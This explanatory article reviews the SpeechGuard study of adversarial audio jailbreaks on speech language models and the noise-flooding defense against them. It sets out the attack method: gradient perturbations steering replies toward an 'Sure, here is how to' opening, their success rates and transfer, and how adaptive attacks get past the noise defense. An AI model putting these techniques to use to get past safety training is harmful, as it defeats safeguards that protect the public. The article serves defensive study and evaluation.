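# SpeechGuard: adversarial audio attacks on speech language models and the noise defense

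## What did SpeechGuard test, and on which models?

*SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether small, computed changes to a recorded question could make speech language models give harmful answers, and whether a simple defense would help. A speech language model joins a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to an audio encoder, so that a person can speak an instruction and receive a written answer. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests. The team, from AWS AI Labs in Amazon's cloud business, posted the paper in May 2024, and the Association for Computational Linguistics published it that August in the Findings volume of its annual conference. Attackers with full access to a model got harmful answers about nine times in ten, while attacks carried over from another model worked about one time in ten. Adding random noise to the recordings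 stopped most attacks that weren't designed to overcome it.

### Refusals and how attackers get past them

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet and some of it vile or dangerous. Developers therefore train the model further, on examples of good answers and on human preferences between answers. Safety alignment is the part of this training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. "Alignment" often has a broader meaning, but Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that they use it in this narrow sense. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safety-aligned model give a harmful answer it would otherwise refuse to give. The word comes from computer security, where people "jailbreak" a phone to get around the maker's restrictions (Qi, Henderson and colleagues,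 2023, *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*).

Early jailbreaks were mostly text that people made up and tried out, such as a role-play or a cover story. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, computed to make a model produce an output the attacker chose. The attacker computes it using the gradient, which shows how much slightly increasing each number in the input would raise or lower the probability of that output. With an image or a recording, the attacker can follow the gradient directly, since a pixel can become slightly brighter and a sound sample slightly larger. This doesn't work with text, because a model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens.

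Qi and colleagues calculated that a small image filling 32 token positions in one of their models can take about 10^362,507 different values, while 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary allow 10^128 combinations. When they ran the same attack through images and through text, the text version needed roughly 12 times as much computation.

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested existing text attacks on puzzles for which they already knew that an attacking string existed. The best method solved 11% of them, and 31% when it had ten times as many tokens to work with. Their image attacks on open models that accept both pictures and text succeeded every time. They concluded that the text attacks were too weak to show that the models were robust. Zou and colleagues supported this conclusion a month later with an automatic search for a string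 of tokens that, when appended to a request, would make the reply open with an agreement. The search drew harmful behavior from the open model Vicuna on 99 of 100 test requests. Strings of this kind also worked on commercial models whose weights the team had never seen, up to 84% of the time for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude. Gradient methods can therefore work on text too, though they take more effort than on images.

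Carlini's and Qi's teams both named audio as a likely next target, and earlier work had already shown that speech models could be attacked. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made DeepSpeech, an open speech recognizer, transcribe recordings as any phrase they chose. The attack never failed, and the added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. *Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) reported 87% success against a speech classifier without knowing its parameters. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) hid the added sound where louder sounds mask it, and people in a listening test could hardly notice it.

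An attacker who forces a false transcript controls the text that reaches a language model further down the line, but that model can still refuse. Peri and colleagues instead studied jailbreaks, which try to overcome the refusal. They describe their work as, to the best of their knowledge, the first study of the safety vulnerability of integrated speech and language models. The claim is reasonable if read narrowly. Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, had already hidden instructions in images and sounds to attack two open models, LLaVA and PandaGPT, but they studied outsiders who work through an unwitting user and did not try to get harmful questions answered. Research at the time focused mostly on images. As late as 2025, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal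 Large Language Models*, compared their work with four earlier surveys, none of which went beyond text and images.

### From sound wave to answer

For *SpeechGuard*, Peri and colleagues adopted the design from *SpeechVerse* (Das, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2024), which feeds features of the sound directly into the language model. The simplest approach is to have a speech recognizer transcribe the words and pass the text to the model, but Das, Dingliwal and colleagues object that this loses tone, intonation and emotion. The two papers came out of the same laboratory in the same month and share many authors.

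In SpeechGuard, the sound first passes through an audio encoder called a Conformer, a type of neural network that combines convolution, which picks up local patterns, with attention, which relates distant parts of a signal. It has 24 layers and 300 million parameters. The team trained it on 300,000 hours of English audio by masking stretches of speech and having the network predict labels for the masked parts, then froze its weights during later training. For this kind of encoder, Das and colleagues use a learned weighted combination of all the layers, because the middle layers often carry more useful information than the last one.

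An encoder turns out far more frames per second than there are tokens in the matching text. A convolutional module therefore shortens the sequence until, in SpeechVerse, each frame covers 80 milliseconds of sound. A five-second question becomes about 63 vectors. Each vector has the same length as a token embedding, the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the language model, so sound and text can sit side by side in one sequence. For a recording *x* and a written text *z*, Das and colleagues write the whole model as

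$$\text{SLM}(x, z) = f_{\text{LLM}}\big([\text{CNN}(x),\ \text{EMB}(z)]\big)$$

where CNN(*x*) is the shortened audio sequence, EMB(*z*) the token embeddings of the text, and the square brackets mean that the two are joined end to end.

The language model is also frozen. Training changes only the convolutional module, the layer weights and a set of LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the language model to adjust its behavior with little computation. Das and colleagues found that training the module and the adapters together from scratch often made the gradients explode, so they split training into stages. In the first stage, the model has no adapters and learns only to transcribe speech, which aligns the audio vectors with the text embeddings. They add the adapters and the other tasks afterwards.

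The lack of an intermediate transcript in this design matters to an attacker. Every step from the waveform to the answer is differentiable, so anyone with the weights can compute how each sample of the recording affects each word of the reply.

### The attacked models

Peri and colleagues attacked four models of their own. Two use Flan-T5-XL, a Google language model with 3 billion parameters. One of these, S-FlanT5, had the speech-recognition pre-training just described, and the other did not. The remaining two use Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral AI, and both had the pre-training. S-Mistral starts from the ordinary Mistral-7B, while S-Mistral-FT starts from a copy that the team had first fine-tuned for safety on the text version of its spoken question-and-answer data.

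These are small speech models from 2023 and 2024, built on language models with almost no safeguards of their own. Given the harmful questions as text, the ordinary Flan-T5-XL answered 2.2% of them safely and the ordinary Mistral-7B 3.9%. Nearly all the refusals under attack therefore came from the Amazon team's own training, and the paper lists as a limitation that it hardly explores speech models built on text models with prior safety training. Peri and colleagues did not test Alexa, Siri or Google Assistant, although the news site VentureBeat named all three in the web address of its story on the study.

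For comparison, *SpeechGuard* included one public model, SpeechGPT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) built at Fudan University. Unlike the Amazon models, SpeechGPT converts speech into discrete units before passing it to the language model. *SpeechGuard* left out two other public models, LLASM and Pengi, because they were not sufficiently safety-aligned to begin with.

### The questions and the judge

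The harmful test questions span 12 categories. Peri and colleagues started with 390 questions and kept 180, which 15 speakers read aloud. They stored each recording at two sampling rates, making 360 audio files. The paper reports its percentages over files, but two copies of the same reading are hardly separate evidence, so the effective sample size is 180 questions. At that size, a safety score near 84% has a sampling error of roughly five percentage points either way. To measure usefulness, the team added 100 harmless questions in synthesized speech.

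SpeechGuard scores the models' answers with three rates. The safety rate is the share of harmful questions that get a safe answer. The relevance rate is the share of answers that address the question, and a refusal counts as relevant if the model declines for safety or ethical reasons. The helpfulness rate is the share of harmless questions that get a useful answer. SpeechGuard measures relevance because a model can give a safe answer to a harmful question simply by misunderstanding it. For example, one model was asked about laundering money and explained lending money instead.

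A judge model, Anthropic's Claude 2.1, assigned the labels. To check it, four of the authors labeled 100 answers by hand for safety and relevance. They tried several wordings of the judge's instructions and kept ones that reached an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines the share of answers given a label that deserve it with the share of deserving answers that get it. Since the team chose the wording on the same 100 answers, the score probably overstates the judge's accuracy somewhat. *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats* (Alexos, Peri and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, used a similar judge and found that it caught only 65% of the answers that people had marked unsafe. If Claude 2.1 also tended to miss unsafe answers, the safety scores below are too high and the later counts of successful attacks are too low.

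### Scores before any attack

| Model | Speech-recognition pre-training | Safe (%) | Relevant (%) | Safe and relevant (%) | Helpful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | no | 98.3 | 98.9 | 97.5 | 26 |
| S-FlanT5 | yes | 97.5 | 99.4 | 97.5 | 42 |
| S-Mistral | yes | 81.4 | 98.9 | 81.1 | 79 |
| S-Mistral-FT | yes | 84.2 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 81 |
| SpeechGPT, spoken input | yes | 61.3 | 73.9 | 43.9 | 63 |

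Only S-Mistral-FT scores over 80% on both safety and helpfulness, although the abstract refers to "models" in the plural. Its lead over S-Mistral in helpfulness is two questions out of 100. S-FlanT5 refuses almost everything it should, but even with pre-training it gives useful answers to fewer than half of the harmless questions. Much of that weakness comes from the language model, since Flan-T5-XL scored only 27% when given the same questions as text, or 53% after fine-tuning.

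Without general instructions in synthesized speech in its training data, S-Mistral-FT was safer (91.9%) but much less helpful (54%). Including those instructions raised both scores for S-Mistral and S-FlanT5. SpeechGuard suggests that the trade-off between safety and helpfulness appears when the underlying language model has already had its own safety tuning.

SpeechGPT scores worse than the other models on every measure, except that it does no worse than S-FlanT5 on helpfulness. Part of the problem is that it has trouble understanding speech. When the questions are typed instead of spoken, its relevance rises from 73.9% to 97.8% and its helpfulness from 63% to 92%. Peri and colleagues claim an improvement of more than 40% in safety over SpeechGPT, which fits the combined column (83.9 against 43.9), but the gap on safety alone is 23 points.

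The team scored the attacks only on recordings that a model had handled properly at first, as measured in the combined column. That left 302 of the 360 recordings for S-Mistral-FT and 158 for SpeechGPT.

### What became of the data

Peri and colleagues withheld their models and training data for fear of misuse, and acknowledged that this limits replication. They said they were considering releasing the benchmark questions with the final version of the paper, but there is no sign that they did. The publisher's entry has the paper but no data, and the *SpeechGuard* page on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, has no links to either. Alexos and colleagues, five of whom had worked on SpeechGuard, wrote in August 2025 that they knew of no public set of jailbreak questions read by real people, and they tested on 66 synthesized questions instead. Outside researchers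 can rebuild the method from the paper, but they cannot rerun it on the original models or, apparently, the original recordings.

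## How did the attacks work, and how often did they succeed?

In the main experiment, the attacker has a full copy of the speech language model and changes only the sound of a recorded question, not its words.

### The white-box attack

To compute a perturbation, the attacker needs a specific text to steer the model toward. Peri and colleagues followed Zou and colleagues' text attack and used only the opening of an answer, which agrees and then restates the question, as in "Sure, here is how to ...". Each token a language model writes depends on the ones before it, so a model that has begun by agreeing tends to continue. An attack can also succeed without this opening. In two of the successful attacks that the team printed, the model began with a safe reply and then gave harmful content.

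The loss is a number that measures how far the model is from writing the target opening. The team used cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. In its standard form, it takes the probability that the model assigns to each target token, given the recording *x* and the earlier target tokens, and adds up the negative logarithms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x,\ y_{<t})$$

A token to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the loss, while a token with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.1. Lowering the loss therefore makes the agreement more probable.

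To lower it, the team used projected gradient descent, a standard method that builds a perturbation in many small steps. Peri and colleagues give the rule for one step as

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x,\epsilon}\left\{x^i - \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}\left(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\left(\mathcal{F}(x^i+\delta),\ y\right)\right)\right\}$$

Here *x^i* is the recording after *i* steps, *x^0* the original recording, *F* the speech language model, *y* the target opening and *δ* the perturbation. ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss, with one value for each audio sample. Sgn keeps only the sign of each value, and *α* is the step size, so every sample moves by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection Π then limits each sample's total change to *ε*. As printed, the formula seems to count the perturbation twice, since *x^i* already contains the changes made so far. The usual form of the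 method computes the gradient at *x^i* alone.

Peri and colleagues left out the projection in their experiments because the attacks succeeded with changes too small for a limit to matter. They call the attack unconstrained, but its other settings still limited the changes. The step size was 0.00001 and the attack ran for at most 100 steps, so no sample could move by more than 100 × 0.00001 = 0.001, a limit the paper doesn't calculate. If the samples run from −1 to 1, as is usual in audio software, this limit is a thousandth of the largest possible value.

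### How quiet the changes were

Peri and colleagues measured the size of a perturbation by the signal-to-perturbation ratio, which is the energy of the original speech divided by the energy of the change, in decibels. For a recording with *M* samples, where *x_o* is the original and *x* the altered version,

$$\text{SPR} = 10 \log_{10}\left(\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (x_{o,j})^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} (x_j - x_{o,j})^2}\right)$$

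A higher ratio means a quieter change. At 60 decibels, the change has one millionth of the energy of the speech and, because energy grows with the square of amplitude, about one thousandth of its amplitude. The successful attacks averaged between 62 and 68 decibels, or between about 1/1,260 and 1/2,500 of the speech's amplitude.

Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on DeepSpeech needed a change only about 31 decibels quieter than the speech. They measured loudness by peaks rather than total energy, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. One likely reason is that they had to force an exact transcript, while a jailbreak can succeed with any of many harmful answers.

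Peri and colleagues call their perturbations "barely perceptible". They report no listening test, but the ratios make the description plausible and perhaps even cautious, since the background noise in most rooms is much louder than the perturbations. They conclude that an attacker does not need the more elaborate techniques that hide a perturbation beneath louder sounds.

Saving the altered recordings as ordinary audio files could weaken changes this small. A 16-bit file can store only values about 0.00003 apart on the scale from −1 to 1. If the speech has a typical amplitude of 0.05, a perturbation at 68 decibels has a typical amplitude of 0.00002, so rounding to the nearest storable value would erase or distort much of it. Peri and colleagues don't say whether they saved the altered recordings as files before scoring them or passed the numbers straight to the model. If they passed them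 straight in, some of the attacks might fail when saved as ordinary files.

### Results with full access

As a baseline, the team added random noise to the same recordings they attacked, at 30 and 60 decibels below the speech. They did this three times at each level and counted a jailbreak if any of the three answers was both unsafe and relevant.

| Model attacked | Speech-recognition pre-training | Recordings | Jailbreak success rate (%) | Average ratio (dB) | With noise at 30 dB (%) | With noise at 60 dB (%) |
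|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | no | 351 | 93.4 | 62 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| S-FlanT5 | yes | 351 | 95.2 | 64 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| S-Mistral | yes | 292 | 96.6 | 68 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| S-Mistral-FT | yes | 302 | 97.0 | 68 | 7.3 | 5.0 |

Computed changes to the audio succeeded almost every time. Random noise never succeeded more than 7.3% of the time, even at 30 decibels, where it had about a thousand times as much energy as at 60. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. The extra safety fine-tuning behind S-Mistral-FT gave little or no protection, as the attack failed on only nine of its 302 recordings.

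Successful attacks on the Mistral models also took fewer steps. Of these, 80% needed fewer than 20 steps, while successful attacks on the Flan-T5 models needed up to 40. This fits the ratios in the table, because longer attacks usually produce louder perturbations.

The four success rates average about 96%, but Peri and colleagues report an average of 90% in their abstract. This is closer to the undefended results in their later test of noise flooding, which range from 90.3% to 93.9%. They don't explain the difference. The later test probably covered fewer than 302 recordings, since no whole number out of 302 rounds to 93.9%.

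### What counted as a success

Each attack stopped at the first answer that the judge model labeled unsafe and relevant, after a second model had screened out gibberish. Each recording therefore had up to 100 chances to receive that label, and one wrong label was enough for a failed attack to count as a success.

If the judge wrongly flags a safe answer, the attack ends and is counted as a jailbreak, whereas if it misses an unsafe answer, the attack continues and will probably produce another. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of safe answers, independently each time, would produce a false success in 63% of attacks that would otherwise run for all 100 steps. The real rate should be much lower, because successive recordings are nearly identical, so the answers are often similar and the judge will tend to label them the same way.

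The noise baseline had three tries per recording and the attack had up to 100, so their success rates allow only a rough comparison. With noise at 60 decibels, S-FlanT5 without pre-training gave an unsafe answer to one of its 351 recordings. Even if every try were independent, 100 tries at that rate would succeed on only about 9% of recordings, against 93.4% for the attack. Noise succeeded more often on S-Mistral-FT, where the same assumption turns 5.0% in three tries into 29% in 20, but the attack had succeeded on at least 77% of recordings by then.

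Wrong labels and luck therefore can't explain most of the successes, though they may have added some. Peri and colleagues don't report giving the noise 100 tries as well, which would have made a fairer baseline, or having people check the answers at which the attacks stopped. They also don't report running the unaltered recordings through the models again as a control, so it isn't clear how much of the "noise" success comes from the noise and how much from ordinary variation in the models' answers or the judge's labels. Some of that success probably has little to do with noise, because the quieter noise did slightly better than the louder noise for S-FlanT5 with pre-training.

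### Transfer to other models

Most people who use a commercial model can't see its weights. An attacker without the weights could estimate the gradient by sending the model many slightly different inputs, but providers may limit the number of queries, and Peri and colleagues considered this method too costly. They instead tested transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes a perturbation on one model, the surrogate, and gives the altered recording to another, the victim.

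The table gives the jailbreak success rate for each pair, with the higher of the victim's two noise results for comparison.

| Victim | From S-FlanT5 without pre-training (%) | From S-FlanT5 with pre-training (%) | From S-Mistral (%) | From S-Mistral-FT (%) | Random noise, higher result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 without pre-training | – | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| S-FlanT5 with pre-training | 6.0 | – | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
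| S-Mistral | 17.8 | 14.2 | – | 19.5 | 3.4 |
| S-Mistral-FT | 11.6 | 6.6 | 11.9 | – | 7.3 |

Peri and colleagues report an average transfer success rate of 10% in their abstract, but the 12 results in the table average 8.0%, and more than half of the sum of those results comes from one victim model, S-Mistral. Transfer clearly works against S-Mistral, succeeding at least four times as often as noise. Against S-Mistral-FT, perturbations from two of the surrogates beat noise by about four percentage points, and those from the third did slightly worse than noise. The comparison somewhat favors noise, which had three tries, while a transferred perturbation apparently had one. The Flan-T5 models resisted almost everything except perturbations from each other, and even those succeeded at most 6% of the time.

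These conditions favored the attacker because all four models use the same frozen audio encoder, and the team trained them on similar data by similar methods. Peri and colleagues therefore call the setting "grey-box", meaning that the attacker knows something about the target model. S-Mistral and S-Mistral-FT are especially similar, yet fewer than one in five perturbations carried over from one to the other. *GRM* (2026) reports that perturbations computed on later audio models were also largely specific to one model, although some reached a success rate of about 70% on another.

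Perturbations made on the Flan-T5 models worked on the Mistral models much more often than the reverse. Peri and colleagues take this as a sign that the Flan-T5 models are more robust, which fits with the larger number of steps needed to attack them directly. Loudness may also have contributed. The Flan-T5 perturbations had signal-to-noise ratios of 62 to 64 decibels, compared with 68 for the Mistral ones, so they had roughly 2.5 to 4 times as much energy relative to the speech. The attack also stopped as soon as a perturbation worked on the surrogate model, so many perturbations may have been barely strong enough to work on it. Transfer rates were low, but a different attack might achieve higher ones.

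### A model from another laboratory

SpeechGPT was the only target model that the Amazon team hadn't built, so it was the only true black-box test. On SpeechGPT's 158 recordings, perturbations from the two S-FlanT5 models succeeded 6.3% and 10.4% of the time. Random noise succeeded 20.3% of the time at 30 decibels and 22.2% at 60. Peri and colleagues give no results for perturbations from the Mistral models.

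The results give no evidence that the computed perturbations had any special effect on SpeechGPT. Random noise had a higher success rate, 20 to 22%, but it again had three tries. If those tries were independent, the success rate for a single try would be about 7 or 8%, much the same as for the transferred perturbations. If noise tended to work on the same recordings every time, the single-try rate would be closer to the full 20%.

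SpeechGPT's use of discrete units may explain this, since a very small change in the sound has no effect unless it changes which unit some stretch of speech is assigned to. The high success rate of random noise also suggests that many of SpeechGPT's refusals were already unstable. Peri and colleagues conclude that safety tests should include random changes as well as computed ones.

SpeechGuard concludes that perturbations from one model can jailbreak another "with reasonable success". This is fair for S-Mistral and arguable for S-Mistral-FT. It doesn't fit the Flan-T5 models, where most results were close to those for noise, or SpeechGPT, the only case that resembles an attack on a product built by someone else.

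### Reusing a perturbation on another question

An attacker with the model's weights might try to save effort by computing one perturbation and adding it to many recordings. To test this, Peri and colleagues took perturbations that had worked on one question and added them to recordings of other questions, against the same model. They cut or repeated each perturbation to match the length of the new recording. They tried ten randomly chosen perturbations on each question and counted the attack as successful if at least one worked.

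The success rates were 5.1% for both S-FlanT5 models, 8.2% for S-Mistral and 7.9% for S-Mistral-FT. The team describes this as "on par with random noise" in the main text but as slightly better in the appendix. The first description fits better once the number of tries is taken into account. If tries were independent, the success rate per perturbation would be between 0.5 and 0.9%, which is no better than a single try with noise for three of the four models. The exception is S-FlanT5 without pre-training, on which noise hardly ever worked.

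Peri and colleagues suggest that the cutting and repeating may have made the perturbations less effective, and they leave open whether a method that accounted for length would work better. With the attack they tested, a perturbation had little effect on recordings other than the one it was made for, so the attacker had to compute a new one for each question.

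## Does adding noise to the audio stop the attacks?

The defense in SpeechGuard adds random noise to every recording before it reaches the model. This stopped more than 90% of attacks that weren't designed to get around it, even when the noise was too faint to notice. Attacks that were designed to get around it still succeeded about two-thirds of the time, but only with perturbations that anyone could hear.

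### How noise flooding works

Peri and colleagues call the defense time-domain noise flooding because it adds noise directly to the waveform. The noise is white Gaussian noise, so each audio sample gets its own random number, drawn from a bell curve centered on zero. The defender chooses only how many decibels quieter than the speech the noise should be, so a lower number means louder noise.

The team reasoned that random noise could drown out the exact values an adversarial perturbation depends on, and that an audio encoder copes well with such noise. Other defenses seemed less suitable. Those for language models worked only on text, and the team judged that adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, would take too much computation.

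They describe noise flooding as a simplified version of randomized smoothing, a defense for classifiers that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) set out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{k}\ P\big(f(x+\eta) = k\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

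Here *f* is the original classifier, *k* a label, *η* the noise and *σ* its standard deviation. A small perturbation barely changes the spread of noisy copies, so it rarely changes which label wins the vote. The defender can calculate a size below which no perturbation will change the winner. Noise flooding makes only one noisy copy and uses the model's answer to it. It doesn't take a vote or estimate how often the model would refuse under other draws of the noise, so it provides no such guarantee.

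Voting is hard when the output is text. In *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, Olivier and Raj (2021) found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically gave 100 different transcripts. They voted word by word instead, usually over 16 copies. They also proved a guarantee for transcripts. If a noisy copy's transcript stays close enough to a given sentence with probability *p*, where *p* is above one half, it will still do so more than half the time after any perturbation smaller than

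$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \Phi^{-1}(1-p)\right)$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The same reasoning would apply to refusals. Suppose a model refuses a question in 99% of noisy copies, which makes *R* about 2.3*σ*. That limit applies to the perturbation's total size over the whole recording, while *σ* is the size of the noise in a single sample. A five-second recording at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, and over that length the noise has a total size of about 283*σ*. The guarantee would therefore cover only perturbations about 120 times smaller in amplitude than the noise, or 42 decibels quieter.

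When the added noise is 60 decibels below the speech, smoothing theory covers only perturbations at least 102 decibels below it. The successful attacks in SpeechGuard were much louder, averaging 62 to 68 decibels below the speech, so if noise that faint stops them, smoothing theory can't explain why.

### Results against the original attack

Peri and colleagues added noise at four levels to the attacked recordings. The table gives the jailbreak success rate at each level.

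| Model | Speech-recognition pre-training | No defense (%) | 60 dB (%) | 48 dB (%) | 30 dB (%) | 24 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | no | 90.3 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| S-FlanT5 | yes | 90.9 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| S-Mistral | yes | 93.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| S-Mistral-FT | yes | 93.9 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The faintest noise, at 60 decibels, stopped more than 90% of the previously successful attacks on every model, even though it was only 2 to 8 decibels louder than the average perturbation.

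Some of the remaining successes may not be caused by the attack, since random noise alone sometimes drew unsafe answers from unattacked recordings. The results also don't show which of the louder noise levels is best. The attack success rates without the defense were three to four points lower than in the main attack test and would fit a test on about half of the recordings (for instance, 160 of 176 is 90.9%, and 137 of 146 is 93.8%). In that case, the difference between 0.6% and 2.5% for S-FlanT5 is about three recordings.

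### Why such faint noise works

The noise defense probably works partly because the attack stopped at the first unsafe answer, so slight noise could undo a perturbation that had barely worked.

A study of a different attack suggests that perturbations can be fragile even after a long search. Chen, Kim and colleagues tested AdvWave-P, which also adds a perturbation to the whole recording, on the open speech language model Qwen2-Audio in *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026). The attack succeeded on 76.7% of 520 harmful requests. They then split each finished perturbation into eight frequency bands and removed one band at a time, without changing the speech itself. The success rate fell to between 5% and 29%, depending on the band removed.

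The drop in success doesn't seem to come from the perturbation being quieter. The lowest band held only about a tenth of the perturbation's energy, but removing it cut success to 24%. When the team instead turned down the whole perturbation to remove as much energy as each band held, success stayed between 75 and 79%. The comparison is imperfect because turning a perturbation down alters the waveform less than cutting out a band does, and a different judge model scored those answers. In a smaller test with 50 requests, attacks using seven of the eight bands succeeded 28% of the time, compared with 80% for all eight.

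These perturbations apparently work only when nearly all of their parts are in place. Chen, Kim and colleagues removed parts of the perturbation but did not test added noise. White noise disturbs every frequency at once, so it could break the perturbations in a similar way. A defender could not copy the removal method directly, because the speech and the perturbation arrive already mixed, and a filter that cut out a frequency band would cut speech too.

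A finished perturbation is fragile, but an attacker can compute a new one. In a pilot with 20 requests, new perturbations limited from the start to a random half of the spectrum succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for perturbations that could use all of it. Perturbations limited to a single band worked much less well, succeeding 0% of the time in one of the two bands tried and 25% in the other.

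### An attacker who expects the noise

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense. Peri and colleagues ran one against S-FlanT5 with speech-recognition pre-training, defended by noise 24 decibels below the speech. It succeeded 68.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% for the original attack at the same noise level. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio fell from 60 decibels without the defense to 10 with it. At 10 decibels, the perturbation has a tenth of the speech's energy and nearly a third of its amplitude, which is plainly audible. It is also 14 decibels louder than the defensive noise.

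The team takes this as evidence that the defense provides "some degree of robustness". That is fair when an attack has to go unnoticed, as when someone plays a doctored recording near another person's device. But in the jailbreaks that SpeechGuard studied, the attacker could be the user, who wants the harmful answer and doesn't care how the recording sounds. A defense that fails two times in three is weak against that person. A provider could reject recordings with too much noise, but that would also turn away people who call from a busy street.

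The true rate could be higher or lower than 68.2%. It could be higher because the attack was limited to 100 steps, and success was still rising after step 50, when it was about 60%. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with more computing power might do better. The rate could be lower because a single unsafe answer during the attack counted as a success, and they don't report whether the same recordings worked again under fresh noise. They give no adaptive results for the Mistral models, which were easier to attack without a defense. They also didn't test noise flooding against transfer attacks, where the attacker lacks the model's weights and would find it harder to adapt.

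In speech recognition, too, noise forced the attack to be louder but did not prevent it. When Olivier and Raj attacked the recognizer DeepSpeech2 with a method that accounted for the randomness of their defense, they could still force the transcript they wanted. The defense raised the perturbation they needed from 27 decibels below the speech to between 14 and 5 decibels below, depending on the version of the defense.

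Other ways of processing the audio have a similar weakness. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) reports that EnCodec, a neural network that compresses audio, stopped almost all of the paper's attacks. A noise-reduction filter at full strength stopped every attack in real recordings, but 70% of the original digital files still worked. The paper warns that attackers who know of such defenses can design around them. Its own attacks withstood shifts in timing once the attackers included such shifts when computing the attacks.

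*AudioJailbreak* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested white Gaussian noise, MP3 compression and AAC compression. When the attacker controlled the whole spoken prompt, noise reduced the attack's success rate more than compression did, but the rate stayed above 20% on the more lenient of the study's two measures, compared with 0 to 2.5% in SpeechGuard at 24 decibels. The discussion of the result gives no noise level, so the difference could come from quieter noise, a stronger attack or a more lenient measure of success. Chen, Song and colleagues suggest that even a weakened perturbation can affect a model with so many possible inputs and outputs.

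They also tested an attacker who plays a sound after someone else's harmless question to make the model reply with a set phrase, such as an insult. Neither noise nor compression reduced the attack's success rate below 90%. But some of the spoken commands worked with no perturbation for the noise to mask, so this result is weaker evidence about noise flooding than it may seem.

### What the noise costs

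To measure the side effects, Peri and colleagues added noise to their 100 harmless questions and counted useful answers.

| Model, with speech-recognition pre-training | No noise (%) | 60 dB (%) | 30 dB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-FlanT5 | 42 | 35 | 30 |
| S-Mistral | 79 | 70 | 71 |
| S-Mistral-FT | 81 | 73 | 69 |

SpeechGuard says in its main text that noise doesn't significantly affect helpfulness, and in its appendix that noise reduces helpfulness by at most 15%. The 15% is a relative loss and covers only the models that were helpful to begin with. It matches the result for S-Mistral-FT, whose helpfulness fell from 81 to 69. S-FlanT5 fell from 42 to 30, a loss of 29%.

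With 100 questions, any one of these drops could be partly chance, but all six comparisons went the same way, by 7 to 12 points. Oddly, noise at 60 decibels reduced helpfulness nearly as much as noise with a thousand times its energy. The models were trained to answer questions from clean synthesized speech, so perhaps even faintly noisy audio was unlike their training data. Ordinary variation between runs could also have contributed, and SpeechGuard reports no repeat run without noise to rule it out. The team suggests training on noisy recordings to reduce the loss. They didn't measure helpfulness at 24 decibels, the level they used against the adaptive attack.

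A later study, *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger loss of performance on ordinary audio. The researchers attacked Qwen2-Audio with a method based on SpeechGuard's and compared several defenses. They measured transcription errors on clean audiobook recordings from LibriSpeech and had a language model score answers in a general audio chat test from 1 to 10.

| Defense | Attacks blocked (%) | Word error rate (%) | Chat score |
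|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 2.64 | 6.77 |
| White noise, 5/255 | 97.6 | 7.25 | 5.96 |
| White noise, 15/255 | 98.6 | 15.56 | 5.47 |
| White noise, 25/255 | 95.9 | 27.88 | 5.25 |
| Denoising software | 99.2 | 3.40 | 6.28 |
| Patching 5% of language-model activations | 96.3 | 3.15 | 6.80 |

In SPIRIT, white noise also blocked nearly all the attacks, but even the quietest setting almost tripled the word errors. Djanibekov and colleagues conclude that noise inevitably degrades the model. But their quietest noise was some 8 to 17 decibels louder than the loudest in SpeechGuard, with roughly 6 to 50 times the energy. This is an estimate from the noise's size, which SPIRIT gives as a fraction of the audio scale. The quietest setting was 5/255, or about 0.02, and Olivier and Raj put noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 at roughly 7 to 11 decibels below the speech in LibriSpeech. (Their text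 prints 0.2, but their tables use 0.02, and 0.2 would be louder than most speech.) The estimate also allows for 5/255 being the noise's maximum instead of its standard deviation, which would make the noise about 5 decibels quieter. SPIRIT's loudest setting, 25/255, was about as loud as the speech itself.

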